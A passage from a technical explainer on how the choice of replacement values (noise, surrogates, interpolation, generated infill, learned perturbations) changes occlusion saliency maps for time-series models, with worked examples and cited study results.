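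None of the surrogates in the table is built to match the values on either side of the window, so the jump at each edge has a variance of about 2σ², as with independent noise. Unlike independent noise, a surrogate has such jumps only at the edges, not at every step. Removing them requires a method that fills the window using the surrounding values.

### Matching the spectrum and the values together

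A phase-randomised surrogate usually has values that are close to normally distributed. For the heater, this again means negative watts. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, match both the spectrum and the values by alternating between the two:

1. Store the original Fourier amplitudes and a sorted list of the original values, then shuffle the series.
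2. Take the Fourier transform of the shuffled series, replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases and transform back.
3. Replace the smallest value in the result with the smallest original value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the order of the values stops changing.

The third step disturbs the spectrum slightly, so the procedure has to repeat. An older version by Theiler and colleagues adjusts the values only once and tends to flatten the spectrum. In 300 tests by Schreiber and Schmitz on strongly correlated data with no nonlinear dynamics, the older version led to false detections 66% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 5%. The iterative version reached the intended rate after about seven rounds.

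The surrogate's amplitudes usually still differ somewhat from the original ones. *The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on forecasting, reports this mismatch as the size of the difference divided by the size of the original amplitudes. An analyst can report the same figure for an occlusion map. A small figure does not guarantee that the phases are fully random. *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) found that both versions can leave correlations among the phases, so the window may retain some structure that the analyst meant to destroy.

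### What noise adds when the model is nonlinear

In a linear model, the average drop over many noise draws equals the drop from using the noise's mean as the replacement. In the eight-step linear example, Gaussian noise with the series' mean and its variance of 9 therefore gives the same expected drops as the series mean.

The spread across draws provides new information, though. With independent noise, the standard deviation of the drop is σ√(Σwₜ²), which is 12.7 for window A and 4.2 for each of the others. Window A's drop was zero under mean substitution, but its large spread shows that the model uses it. Each window's standard deviation is therefore worth mapping next to its average drop.

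In a nonlinear model, the average changes too. For one overwritten step with mean μ and variance σ²,

expected output ≈ f(μ) + ½f″(μ)σ².

Here f″ is the curvature, the rate at which the model's slope changes. The slope has no effect on the average because the noise falls equally above and below μ. When the noise is independent across several time steps, the average includes a curvature term for each step. Correlated noise adds further terms for each pair of steps.

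If the output is x² and the original value is 1, replacing it with the mean of 0 lowers the output by 1. Replacing it with draws from N(0, 1) gives an expected output of 1, the variance of the noise, so the expected drop is zero. The drops differ because replacing with noise compares the original with the whole range of the data, not just the single point at its centre.

The same effect occurs in classifiers. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a probability of 0.90 when the window contains the mean, and noise varies its raw score around that point with a standard deviation of 1. The S-shaped function that turns the score into a probability has a curvature of −0.072 there. The expected probability is therefore about 0.90 − 0.036 = 0.864, although the average raw score has not changed. Below a probability of 0.5 the curvature is positive and the same noise raises the output, so noise pulls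 probabilities towards 0.5.

The formula is an approximation for small variances and smooth models. Many networks contain rectified linear units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a unit has a corner at zero, so its curvature there is undefined, but replacing an input of zero with noise from N(0, 1) still raises its expected output from 0 to 0.40.

### One draw is not a map

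Each draw gives a different drop, so the analyst replaces every window K times and averages the drops. If the drops from single draws have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√K. With s = 0.2 and 25 draws, the standard error is 0.2/5 = 0.04. Halving it to 0.02 takes 100 draws. For the earlier map of 96 windows, 25 draws per window require 2,400 reruns of the model.

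With an error of 0.04, many windows still can't be ranked reliably. The first two windows in the 12-step example had drops of 0.02 and 0.10. If their errors are independent, the difference of 0.08 has an error of about 0.057, so another set of draws could reverse their order.

A single draw is much worse. Suppose none of the 96 windows has any effect on average, and the drops are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest drop in the map will typically be about 0.5, and a new random seed will move it to a different window. Code that draws one noise series and reuses it for every window gives the same map each time, which can hide the map's dependence on that one draw.

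The analyst should also average the signed drops before taking any absolute value. In the same example, averaging absolute drops gives every window a score of about 0.16 even though the true effect is zero, and using more draws does not reduce that score.

### What studies mean by "noise"

Papers use "noise" for very different operations. Šimić and colleagues draw values uniformly from −1 to 1. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, which here is 4/12 = 1/3, whereas a z-normalised series has a variance of 1. This noise therefore varies too little to match the signal, and it can never produce a heartbeat peak of 4.

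In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) draw random values between a minimum and a maximum. Baer and colleagues include a uniform scheme that uses the limits of each series. These limits depend on the most extreme values. If a z-normalised heart recording runs from −1 to 4, uniform noise over that range has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of about 2.1, whereas the recording has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

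Other schemes leave the original values partly in place. Šimić and colleagues also test blends with 50% or 25% noise, and they classify reversing a window as "noise injection" although it involves no randomness. *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the signal, with a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the signal's own. Adding noise this way tests whether the model tolerates small errors, but it cannot show what happens when the window's contents are removed.

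Šimić and colleagues describe an evaluation method by Turbé and co-workers that also changes the model, by adding the same kind of noise to its training data. The noise then differs less from what the model was trained on, but the method requires retraining and so cannot explain a model already in use. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* also found in preliminary tests that such training made classifiers other than deep networks less accurate.

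### Choosing and documenting a scheme

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to remove. Gaussian noise fitted to the series is adequate if neighbouring steps barely correlate and the values are roughly normal. For a stationary, correlated signal, a phase-randomised surrogate removes the timing of events but keeps the frequency spectrum, and the iterative version suits skewed or bounded values. If all the series are aligned to a common event, copying each replacement window from one other series keeps the shapes realistic. When the model may rely on frequency content, the analyst should also use a scheme that destroys the spectrum, because a surrogate preserves it and so cannot reveal that reliance.

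A quick check is to compare the variance of step-to-step differences before and after replacement. A tenfold increase means the noise is much too rough. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* uses more general measures. One estimates how densely real series cluster around each altered one. Another, maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the group of altered series and the group of originals. These measures can show that the altered series are unusual, but not whether the difference affects the model's output.

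If the window covers several related channels, the analyst should draw them jointly. Suppose systolic blood pressure has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15, and diastolic pressure has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. Independent normal draws put the systolic value below the diastolic one, which is impossible, in about 1.3% of steps. With fresh draws at each step, this affects more than a quarter of 25-step windows. If the draws share a correlation of 0.8, it happens in fewer than one step in 100,000. For two channels, the analyst can draw independent standard normal values z₁ and z₂ and write

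r₁ = μ₁ + σ₁z₁ and r₂ = μ₂ + σ₂(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂),

where ρ is now the correlation between the channels. For phase-randomised surrogates, the review by Schreiber and Schmitz gives an equally simple rule, which is to add the same random angles to the phases of every channel. This preserves the timing of the channels relative to each other. Drawing a new set of angles for each channel would destroy it.

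Drawing noise for both channels jointly does not preserve their correlation when the analyst replaces only one, because the other keeps its recorded values. Schreiber and Schmitz point out that if a surrogate must keep both its own spectrum and its full correlation with a fixed signal, there is nothing left to randomize. The analyst then has to relax one requirement or predict the replaced channel from the other.

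The written record should let another person produce the same noise. It needs the distribution, the data that supplied its parameters, the treatment of time and channels, the number of draws, the seed and the remaining error. One line can hold all of this:

Each window covers 25 steps, and all three channels are replaced together. The replacement values come from phase-randomised surrogates of each z-normalised test series, with the same random angles in every channel. The signed drops are averaged over 100 draws per window (seed 7), and the largest standard error is 0.02.

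## Filling the gap from its surroundings, and models that accept missing input

Zeros, means and matched noise are not fitted to the values on either side of the window, so they usually leave a jump at each edge. Other schemes use the surrounding signal to choose the replacement. The simplest extend or copy part of that signal, while the most elaborate train a second model to generate a plausible stretch. However, a replacement that fits its surroundings closely may put back the evidence that the analyst meant to remove. Some recent forecasting models need no replacement because they accept input with gaps.

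### Extending, interpolating and copying

In the table, p is the last value before the window, q is the first value after it, and L is the window length.

| Scheme | Value written at the j-th step of the window | Jumps at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward | p | Usually at the end only |
| Linear interpolation | p + (q − p) × j/(L + 1) | None beyond the slope of the line |
| Neighbour copy | The value L steps earlier | Usually at both ends |
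| Local average | Mean of the steps within a fixed distance of this one | Usually small |

If a heart rate is 70 just before a four-step window and 80 just after it, carrying the last value forward fills the window with 70s and leaves a jump of 10 at the end. Linear interpolation fills it with 72, 74, 76 and 78.

Zhang and colleagues use linear interpolation in CoLaX to reduce discontinuities. CoLaX selects candidate segments of a series, overwrites different combinations of them and computes each segment's Shapley value from the classifier's outputs. Interpolation suits slowly changing signals such as room temperature, but across a heartbeat or a machine's vibration it removes the fluctuations, just as a constant does. The interpolated line also depends on only two readings, so noise in either one tilts the whole replacement. Averaging a few readings on each side reduces this effect.

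A window at the end of the series has no following value q, so interpolation has to carry the preceding value p forward. Forecasting models often rely most on the latest values, so the replacement method changes where saliency scores are most likely to be highest.

Carrying an earlier value forward is an older choice for clinical data. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) used it to test finished maps, because deleting one measurement does not remove its effect when neighbouring measurements correlate with it. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) explains that this test carries the earlier value forward to the end of the series. An occlusion map instead restores the signal after each window, so later values can still reveal what the window contained.

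Copying a neighbouring stretch keeps the signal's texture but can disturb its timing. If each heartbeat lasts 40 steps and the window covers 25, copying the preceding 25 steps puts the wrong part of a beat into the gap. Copying from 40 steps earlier keeps the timing, but the drop then measures how this beat differs from the previous one. Whether interpolation or neighbour copying ranks higher in deletion tests depends on the dataset and the model.

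Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) proposed local averages as replacement values in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, the paper that introduced Dynamask. An average centred on a step normally includes that step's original value, so a five-step average turns a one-step spike into a bump five steps wide and one-fifth as high, which a sensitive model may still detect. Averaging only steps outside the window being replaced avoids this.

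### Generating a plausible stretch

A generative model learns how the training series behave and produces new values that fit the rest of a given series. Several sets of values may fit equally well, so the analyst averages the drop over several draws, as with matched noise, except that each draw depends on the values around the window.

Tonekaboni and colleagues used a generator in FIT, a method for models that update their prediction with each new set of measurements. A recurrent network supplies a normal distribution for the next measurements, including the correlations between channels. To score a new blood pressure reading, FIT keeps that reading and draws the other channels' new values to go with it. The score is

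KL(full prediction ‖ previous prediction) − KL(full prediction ‖ prediction with only this reading kept).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The score is high if the single reading accounts for most of the change in the prediction. FIT reverses occlusion by keeping the value under test and replacing the others.

In simulated data with a changing hidden state, FIT scored 0.171 for finding the decisive values, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Occlusion with random values from each channel's own distribution scored 0.025. On simpler data in which a single spike determined the label, occlusion scored 0.932 and FIT scored 0.866. FIT changes the scoring rule as well as the replacement, so these results do not isolate the effect of the generator.

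WinIT, by Leung and colleagues, is closer to occlusion. It overwrites one channel from step a to step b with generated values and measures the change in the prediction at step b. It then repeats this for steps a + 1 to b and subtracts the second change from the first to get the contribution of step a. The generator receives only the values before step a. WinIT averages three draws, because more draws did not significantly improve performance.

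A generator that receives only earlier values produces a forecast, which may not join up with the signal after the window. The forecast may also be inconsistent with other channels. WinIT's generator does not receive the other channels' values inside the window, although the model being explained does. If diastolic blood pressure rises suddenly in the window, the generated systolic pressure will not rise with it, and the pair may be physically impossible.

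Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, fill a gap using the values on both sides of it. They hide random intervals in complete series, then train a transformer, a network that can relate any time step to any other, to fill them in. The training objective includes the squared distance between the generated values and the hidden originals. It also includes a term from a second network, which learns to distinguish filled series from real ones.

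The two parts of the loss favour different replacements. The average of all the plausible stretches has the smallest expected squared error, but it is usually smoother than any of them, and the second network penalises this unrealistic smoothness. The squared error also rewards the generator for reproducing the original, although the stated aim is to produce plausible alternatives.

### Learning the replacement with the mask

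Instead of training a generator in advance, Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, learns the replacement and the saliency map together. The method uses the masking formula given earlier, with a network N supplying the replacement:

m·x + (1 − m)·N(x).

The mask m can take any value between 0 and 1, and N reads the series in both directions. Training minimises

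λ₁Σ|m| + λ₂Σ|N(x)| + the difference between the original and new outputs.

The first term favours replacing as much as possible, and the last favours keeping the output unchanged. Values that still have a high m after training are the important ones.

The middle term penalises N(x) to discourage N from copying the series. Without it, N could learn to do so, and the model would receive the original input even with m = 0 everywhere. The output would then not change, and the map would mark nothing as important. Because the penalty pulls the replacement towards zero, the learned replacement is still partly zero-masking, and its meaning still depends on the scale of the data.

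Enguehard tested the method on simulated series of 200 steps and three channels, in which the important values were known. The method scored 0.885 for precision, the share of highlighted values that were important, and 0.781 for recall, the share of important values that it highlighted. Ordinary occlusion scored 0.866 for precision and 0.393 for recall. Dynamask, which learns a mask but uses a fixed replacement rule, scored 0.711 and 0.763, so most of the method's gain over Dynamask was in precision.

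A learned replacement measures something different from an ordinary drop in the output. It is trained to preserve the output, so a stretch appears important only if training finds no suitable substitute. The replacement also depends on the model being explained, so two models' maps may differ because the models use the signal differently or because their learned replacements differ.

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that learned replacements may still be out of distribution, or may not represent a real alternative to the original. Its method trains the replacement to resemble series from other classes. The map then shows what distinguishes the original series from those classes, a narrower comparison than one with typical data.

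### Should the replacement look real?

Meng and colleagues argue that a classifier's response to unfamiliar input may not reflect what it learned in training. To test their generator, they replaced a random 20% or 50% of the values in each test series with generated values, zeros or random noise, and measured how often the classifier still gave the original label. Accuracy was generally highest with generated values, which they take as evidence that the generated inputs were closer to the training data.

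The opposing view is that a good infill restores the evidence it was supposed to remove, which would also keep accuracy high. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It made restoration easy by overwriting randomly chosen individual values. With 20% overwritten, about 64% of the overwritten values still have both neighbours in place. A more decisive test would plant the evidence for a class in one known window and overwrite that whole window. If the classifier still recognised the class, either the replacement must have restored the evidence or the rest of the series must have contained it too.

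A smooth ramp shows the problem. The series is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, and the model uses only steps 5 and 6 and outputs their sum, 22.

| Replacement | Values written at steps 5 and 6 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 22 |
| Series mean | 9, 9 | 4 |
| Carry-forward | 8, 8 | 6 |
| Neighbour copy | 6, 8 | 8 |
| Linear interpolation | 10, 12 | 0 |

Interpolation recreates the missing stretch, so the model receives its original input. The drop would be zero for any model, even one that depended entirely on those two steps.

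Both results are defensible because the two kinds of replacement measure different things. A realistic replacement measures how much information the window gave the model beyond what the rest of the series already implied, which on the ramp is none. A replacement that ignores the surroundings tests whether the output depends on the values stored in the window. Here it does, so a faulty sensor at steps 5 and 6 would change the output.

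In Enguehard's example, a series contains regular spikes followed by a larger one, and the question is whether the third spike matters. Flattening it changes the input considerably, while replacing it with another ordinary spike changes little, so he concludes that it is unimportant. This is reasonable if the model responds to the unusual final spike. But if the model recognises a regular rhythm by checking for a spike at every expected position, replacing each spike with another would leave the map blank, even though the model needs them all.

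How much a realistic replacement restores depends on the window length. Take the earlier process in which neighbouring values have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and suppose the nearest recorded values are d steps away on either side. The share of a missing value's variance that they cannot predict is

(1 − ρ²ᵈ)/(1 + ρ²ᵈ).

For a one-step window, d = 1 and the share is 0.10, so the neighbours restore about 90% of the variance. In the middle of a 25-step window, d = 13 and the share is 0.88. The best prediction there is close to the mean, and a straight line between the edges is slightly worse than the mean, with an error variance of 1.02 times the signal's. A long window therefore limits how much a replacement can restore in this kind of signal, but it does so less in a regular heartbeat, because earlier and later beats show what is missing.

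The linear model's output drops by Σ wₜ(xₜ − rₜ) when the values xₜ are replaced with rₜ. With a perfect generator, the average rₜ equals the value predicted from the rest of the series, so predictable values score near zero however large their weights are.

More realistic replacements have not clearly produced better maps. Meng and colleagues compared two versions of LIME, a method that overwrites many random combinations of values and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. One version replaced values with zeros and the other used their generator. They counted how many of the top-ranked values they had to replace before the classifier changed its answer, where fewer is better. The generator version needed fewer replacements on 11 of 20 datasets and more on the other nine, even though the test also used the generator to replace values. They also found that a more accurate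 infilling model made no significant difference to the final explanations.

### Forecasters that accept gaps

Some recent models accept a series with the window missing. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, use this ability to explain forecasts of electricity demand in south-western Germany. Foundation models learn from large and varied collections of series, and users can apply them to new data without further training. The two they use, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, accept histories of different lengths and optional extra inputs, such as the weather.

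The method hides inputs in several ways:

- To hide the oldest values, it gives either model a shorter history.
- To hide later values from Chronos-2, it marks them as missing. The model stores them as zeros internally but adds a special marker that distinguishes them from measured zeros.
- To hide later values from TabPFN-TS, which cannot handle missing values in the series it forecasts, it deletes those rows from the input table.
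- To hide temperature, sunshine or the holiday indicator, it removes that input entirely.

Deleting rows does not shift the remaining values as long as each row records its own time.

Hertel and colleagues divide the history into four periods, from the last day to more than four weeks ago. With the three extra inputs, this gives seven groups and 2⁷ = 128 combinations of present and hidden groups, few enough to compute exact Shapley values without drawing replacements from other series. When all seven groups are hidden, no input is left, so they use the average past demand as the prediction. This average is still a reference value, but it replaces an output instead of an input. An occlusion map that hides one window at a time would not need it.

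Even when a model accepts missing input, a gap is not necessarily neutral. As with written-in values, the model may have learned that gaps carry information, and hiding values can disturb its internal normalisation. Its training data may also have contained only short gaps. The explanations for the demand forecasts matched what experts know about weather and holidays, but that agreement does not rule out these effects.

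Using a model that accepts missing input does not settle the dispute about realism either. A capable forecaster can infer a missing part of a ramp from the values around it, so its output may barely change. As with separate infilling, the drop then measures what the window adds to its surroundings. This approach does at least avoid the errors of a separate generator.

### Training on the same corruption

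If a classifier cannot accept gaps, developers can train it on data that contains the replacement values. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) corrupted a random amount of each batch when training convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, then used the same kind of corruption to test saliency maps.

ROAR, an earlier method for images, deletes the pixels ranked highest in a saliency map from both the training and test sets, then trains a new model. Turbé and colleagues object that the new model may use different features from the original. Their method needs no retraining after the map is made, because the original model is already trained on corrupted inputs.

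However, training on corrupted series can change which evidence the model uses. Suppose the same warning sign appears in two channels. An ordinary classifier might use only one, and occluding that channel would produce a large drop. If either channel is sometimes corrupted, training encourages the classifier to use both, and occluding one may then have little effect. The map would describe the new classifier correctly but mislead anyone who used it to explain the old one. The method works best when developers plan for it and deploy the model they explain.

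Training data can have this effect by accident. Meng and colleagues found that zeros preserved accuracy better than generated values on one dataset, recordings of insect wingbeats. They suggest this was because about 57% of the values were missing and they had filled them with zeros before training. But familiarity with zeros cannot be the whole explanation, because the generator did better on a dataset of spoken Arabic digits with the same share of zero-filled values.

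### Measuring resemblance to real data

The two checks mentioned for matched noise, and KL divergence, work as follows:

- **Kernel density estimation** places a small bump of probability around every real series and adds them up. It then reports the logarithm of the total at each overwritten series.
- **KL divergence** averages log(p/q) over one distribution, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same value. It is zero if they are identical.
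- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses a similarity function k. In its squared form, it adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. It is close to zero if the sets are alike.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* reports all three for its own generator, TimeX++, and for simpler replacements. The figures below are for SeqComb-UV, a synthetic dataset of single-channel, 200-step series.

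| Replacement | Log density (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | MMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −90.09 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Mean | −83.04 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Values drawn from the dataset | −100.05 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++ | −57.93 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Values drawn from the dataset are the worst replacement by the first two measures and the best by MMD. This is probably because they have the right overall range but do not fit the series around them, so the set can look right as a whole even when each series looks wrong. If an analyst reported only one measure, the replacement they recommended could therefore depend on which measure they chose.

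On the other three synthetic datasets, TimeX++ scored best on every measure. But its training objective includes a KL term, so part of this success is by design. Removing that term reduced its score for finding the known important values from 0.891 to 0.830 on one synthetic dataset, from 0.759 to 0.748 on another and from 0.660 to 0.642 on heart recordings. Matching the data distribution therefore helped, but only slightly on two of the three datasets. These tests also kept only the parts that the map marked as important and replaced everything else, which is a much larger change than overwriting one window.

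For an occlusion map, the analyst should compute the measures on the window and a short margin around it. A 25-step window is only 5% of a 500-step series, and the unchanged 95% can hide an obvious fault. Comparing two random halves of the real data gives a useful reference, because even two sets of real series will not score exactly zero.

None of these measures shows whether the replacement removed anything. A scheme that writes the original values back would match the real data perfectly and give a drop of zero in every window. The analyst therefore needs a second check, such as the correlation between the replacement and the original values inside the window, across many series. On the ramp, interpolation gives a correlation of 1. The analyst can also train a small classifier on the replaced windows alone. If it predicts the class well above chance, the replacement still contains evidence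 for that class.

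## How the map changes when only the replacement changes

Keeping the series, the model and the windows fixed isolates the effect of the replacement. An eight-step series is short enough to work through by hand:

(1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0)

The series has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1.4375. The model outputs the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring steps, so it responds only to changes. This series goes up by 2, down by 1 and down by 2, so the output is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

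Four non-overlapping windows of two steps each cover the series. The noise in the last column is independent at every step and has the same mean and variance as the series.

| Window | Original values | Drop with zero | Drop with series mean | Expected drop with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −5 | 0.94 | −3.38 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 0 | 4.38 | −1.38 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | −4 | 0.38 | −5.38 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.56 | −5.88 |

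The drop is largest in magnitude in window 1 with zero-masking, window 2 with the mean and window 4 with noise, so the most important window is different in each map. If the pipeline had z-normalised the series first, the zero and mean columns would be identical.

### Where the drops come from

Each drop equals the sum of the squared changes that the replacement removes minus the sum of those it creates. Zero and the mean are constant across the window, so they can create changes only at its edges.

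In window 1, zero-masking turns the rise from 1 to 3 into a rise from 0 to 3. The squared change grows from 4 to 9, so the drop is −5. In window 3, zero-masking replaces two descents, from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 0, with one descent from 3 to 0. The square of one large change is bigger than the sum of the squares of two smaller changes that add up to it. Here the sum grows from 1 + 4 = 5 to 9, so the drop is −4.

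Windows 2 and 4 both have a drop of zero, but for different reasons. Window 4 already contains zeros, so the model receives the original series. Window 2 contains the peak, and overwriting it replaces a rise of 2 and a fall of 1 with a fall of 1 and a rise of 2. The input is very different, but the sum of the squared changes is the same.

Replacing with the mean gives window 2 the largest drop because the mean, 1.25, lies between the neighbouring values of 1 and 2. This removes squared changes totalling 5 and adds only 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. In windows 1 and 3, the squared changes at the new edges are nearly as large as those they replace, so the drops are small. In window 4, the mean raises a flat ending from 0 to 1.25, which adds a squared change of 1.5625 where there was none.

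Noise has the same expected effect as the mean, plus a contribution from its variance σ². Each edge adds σ² = 1.4375 to the expected output, and the difference between the two noise values adds 2σ² = 2.875. Windows 1 and 4 have one edge each because they lie at the ends of the series, so noise gives them expected drops 4.3125 lower than the mean does. Windows 2 and 3 have two edges each, so their expected drops are 5.75 lower. All four expected drops are negative because the noise is rougher than the series.

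Smoother noise would reduce this effect. Neighbouring steps in the series have a correlation of about 0.54. Noise with that correlation inside the window would raise every expected drop by about 1.55, making the drop for window 2 slightly positive, at 0.17.

The drop also varies widely between noise draws. If the noise is normally distributed, the drop from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 8.2 in window 3 and 6.2 in window 4, while the expected drops differ by only 0.5. The analyst would need about 1,700 draws per window to make that difference twice its standard error.

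### Signed drops and absolute drops

Whether two of these maps agree depends on whether the analyst keeps the sign.

| Replacement | Windows by signed drop, highest first | Windows by absolute drop, largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 and 4 tied, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 and 4 tied |
| Series mean | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| Noise | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |

A rank correlation compares two orderings on a scale from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The signed orders for the mean and noise have a rank correlation of 1. For the absolute drops, the ranks of windows 1 to 4 differ by 0, 3, 2 and 1, so the correlation is

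1 − 6(0² + 3² + 2² + 1²)/(4 × 15) = −0.4.

Noise lowers every drop by a similar amount, which preserves the signed order here but makes all the drops negative. Window 2 still has the highest signed value, but that value is now the closest to zero, so window 2 ranks last instead of first when the analyst discards the sign.

Zero-masking gives a third picture. Its correlation with the mean is −0.11 for signed drops and −0.74 for absolute drops.

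The perfect agreement between the signed orders for the mean and noise is also sensitive to the noise variance. If the noise had the same mean but a variance of 2, the expected drops for windows 3 and 4 would be −7.63 and −7.56, which would reverse their order.

A model that adds up its inputs behaves differently. Its output for the original series is 10. Replacing windows 1 to 4 one at a time with zero gives drops of 2, 6, 2 and 0. Replacing them with the mean gives drops of −0.5, 3.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and noise gives the same expected drops as the mean because the model is linear. Every window has the same total weight, so ranking the windows by signed drop gives the same order under all three schemes.

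The absolute order still changes, even for this simple model. Window 4 is last with zero and second with the mean.

### What researchers have compared

Most research that varies the replacement value does so when testing finished maps, rather than when making them. Examples include the tests by Baer and colleagues and *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), which uses zeros and Gaussian noise to test occlusion maps and two kinds of gradient map. Such tests can rank maps, but they don't show whether changing the replacement during occlusion would change which time steps the map highlights.

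*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* computes Shapley-value maps with two replacements, zero and the time-step mean, across five datasets and four classifiers. The two kinds of map received similar scores in most cases, but the study did not measure how closely the maps matched. Similar scores are weak evidence of similar maps, since the zero and mean maps in *OperatorSHAP* scored about equally well despite being almost unrelated.

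Mujkanovic and colleagues define six replacements for time series, but their main experiment uses only one, values from other real series. The experiment varied the classifier and correlated different classifiers' maps of the same series on 33 datasets. Most of the median correlations over time were below 0.40. Fixing the classifier and varying the replacement in the same design would directly measure the replacement's effect. Mujkanovic and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Guillemé and co-workers, in which values from real series gave explanations at least as faithful as constants did, and often more faithful. This result doesn't show how much the explanations overlap.

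Software differences could confuse such a comparison, but they appear to matter little for occlusion. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods through different libraries to a classifier of 12-lead heart recordings. With matching settings, the libraries produced identical occlusion maps. But two implementations of integrated gradients produced very different maps, with a mean rank correlation of −0.14 over 443 recordings, although both used a zero baseline and 50 steps.

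### Singing detection under different replacements

*Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) compares the explanations themselves, using a convolutional network that estimates whether someone is singing at the centre of a 1.6-second excerpt of music. The network's input is a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency band over time.

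They used SoundLIME, an audio version of LIME that overwrites random combinations of ten segments, cut from the spectrogram either by time or by frequency. The explanation consists of the three segments with the largest weights in the fitted linear model. Mishra and colleagues tried five replacements:

- zero
- the lowest value in the dataset
- the lowest value in the excerpt
- the mean of the excerpt
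- Gaussian noise, standardised with the training data's statistics for each frequency band

They first explained eight excerpts with all five replacements. In seven, no segment appeared in the top three under every replacement. For one sung excerpt, with segments numbered from 0 to 9, the top three were 1, 4 and 3 with zero; 5, 7 and 8 with the mean; and 1, 8 and 2 with noise. In two excerpts divided by frequency, however, zero and the mean gave the same top three bands in the same order.

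A larger experiment used 800 excerpts from one music collection and 1,000 from another. It left out the dataset minimum, which had given unstable results, and compared the top three segments under each remaining replacement with the top three under zero. The mean shared the most segments with zero, while noise shared fewer and often none. By chance, two sets of three segments drawn from ten would share 0.9 on average, and none 29% of the time.

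Zero and the mean may give similar results because of how the data are scaled. The model's input is a normalised, logarithmic spectrogram, in which zero does not necessarily represent silence. Mishra and colleagues warn that writing zeros into such a spectrogram can make quiet passages louder.

Some of the disagreement comes from SoundLIME's random sampling. When Mishra and colleagues ran the method five times with zeros, the five top-three lists typically contained four different segments in total, rather than the three that identical lists would contain, even with at least 50,000 samples per run. Ten segments allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so running each combination once would have removed this variation for the constant replacements. Still, lists that differ by one segment disagree much less than lists with no segments in common.

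The method also differs from an occlusion map in two ways that could affect the overlap. It overwrites several segments at once, which moves the input further from the original, and it ranks segments by the absolute value of their weights. The eight-step example shows how discarding the sign can create disagreement.

### Checking the segments against known singing

Mishra and colleagues built excerpts with known answers to find out which replacement was most accurate. They took songs with separate vocal and instrumental recordings, and swapped three of the ten time segments in an instrumental excerpt for vocals. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the model correctly detected singing. This time they ranked only the segments that supported the prediction.

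| Replacement | Found all three sung segments | Found at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt mean | About 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt minimum | 7.2% | 62.7% |

Choosing segments at random would find all three sung segments in 0.8% of excerpts and at least two in 18%. The mean, zero and noise were almost equally good at finding at least two, and differed mainly in whether they also found the third. The excerpt minimum was clearly worse, although it is the replacement closest to silence.

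Mishra and colleagues recommend the mean for explanations over time with this model. However, the known answers mark all the singing, including parts the model may not use. Because the model classifies only the centre of the excerpt, it may give little weight to singing near the ends, and an accurate map would then leave out a sung segment. The excerpts also differed from the model's training songs, which normally had instruments playing behind the voice.

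### Similar replacements give similar maps

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* found much closer agreement in a small experiment. Crabbé and van der Schaar made masks for 100 simulated series with three replacements: a Gaussian blur over time, a moving average and an average of past values only. The blur and moving-average masks agreed on 85% of the inputs, and each agreed with the past-average masks on 80%.

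All three replacements are local averages, so the experiment does not test zero or noise. Some agreement between masks is also inevitable because most inputs in these series are unimportant. Two unrelated masks that each marked a quarter of the inputs would agree on 62.5% of all inputs. Dynamask also searches for a whole set of important inputs at once, so changing the replacement may affect its masks and an occlusion map differently.

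### When a model mistakes the patch for an object

A replacement can add false evidence. For example, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained neural networks to control simulated robot arms from camera images. They made occlusion maps by blurring one part of the image at a time. Earlier researchers had introduced the blur because a network might mistake a grey square for part of a grey object.

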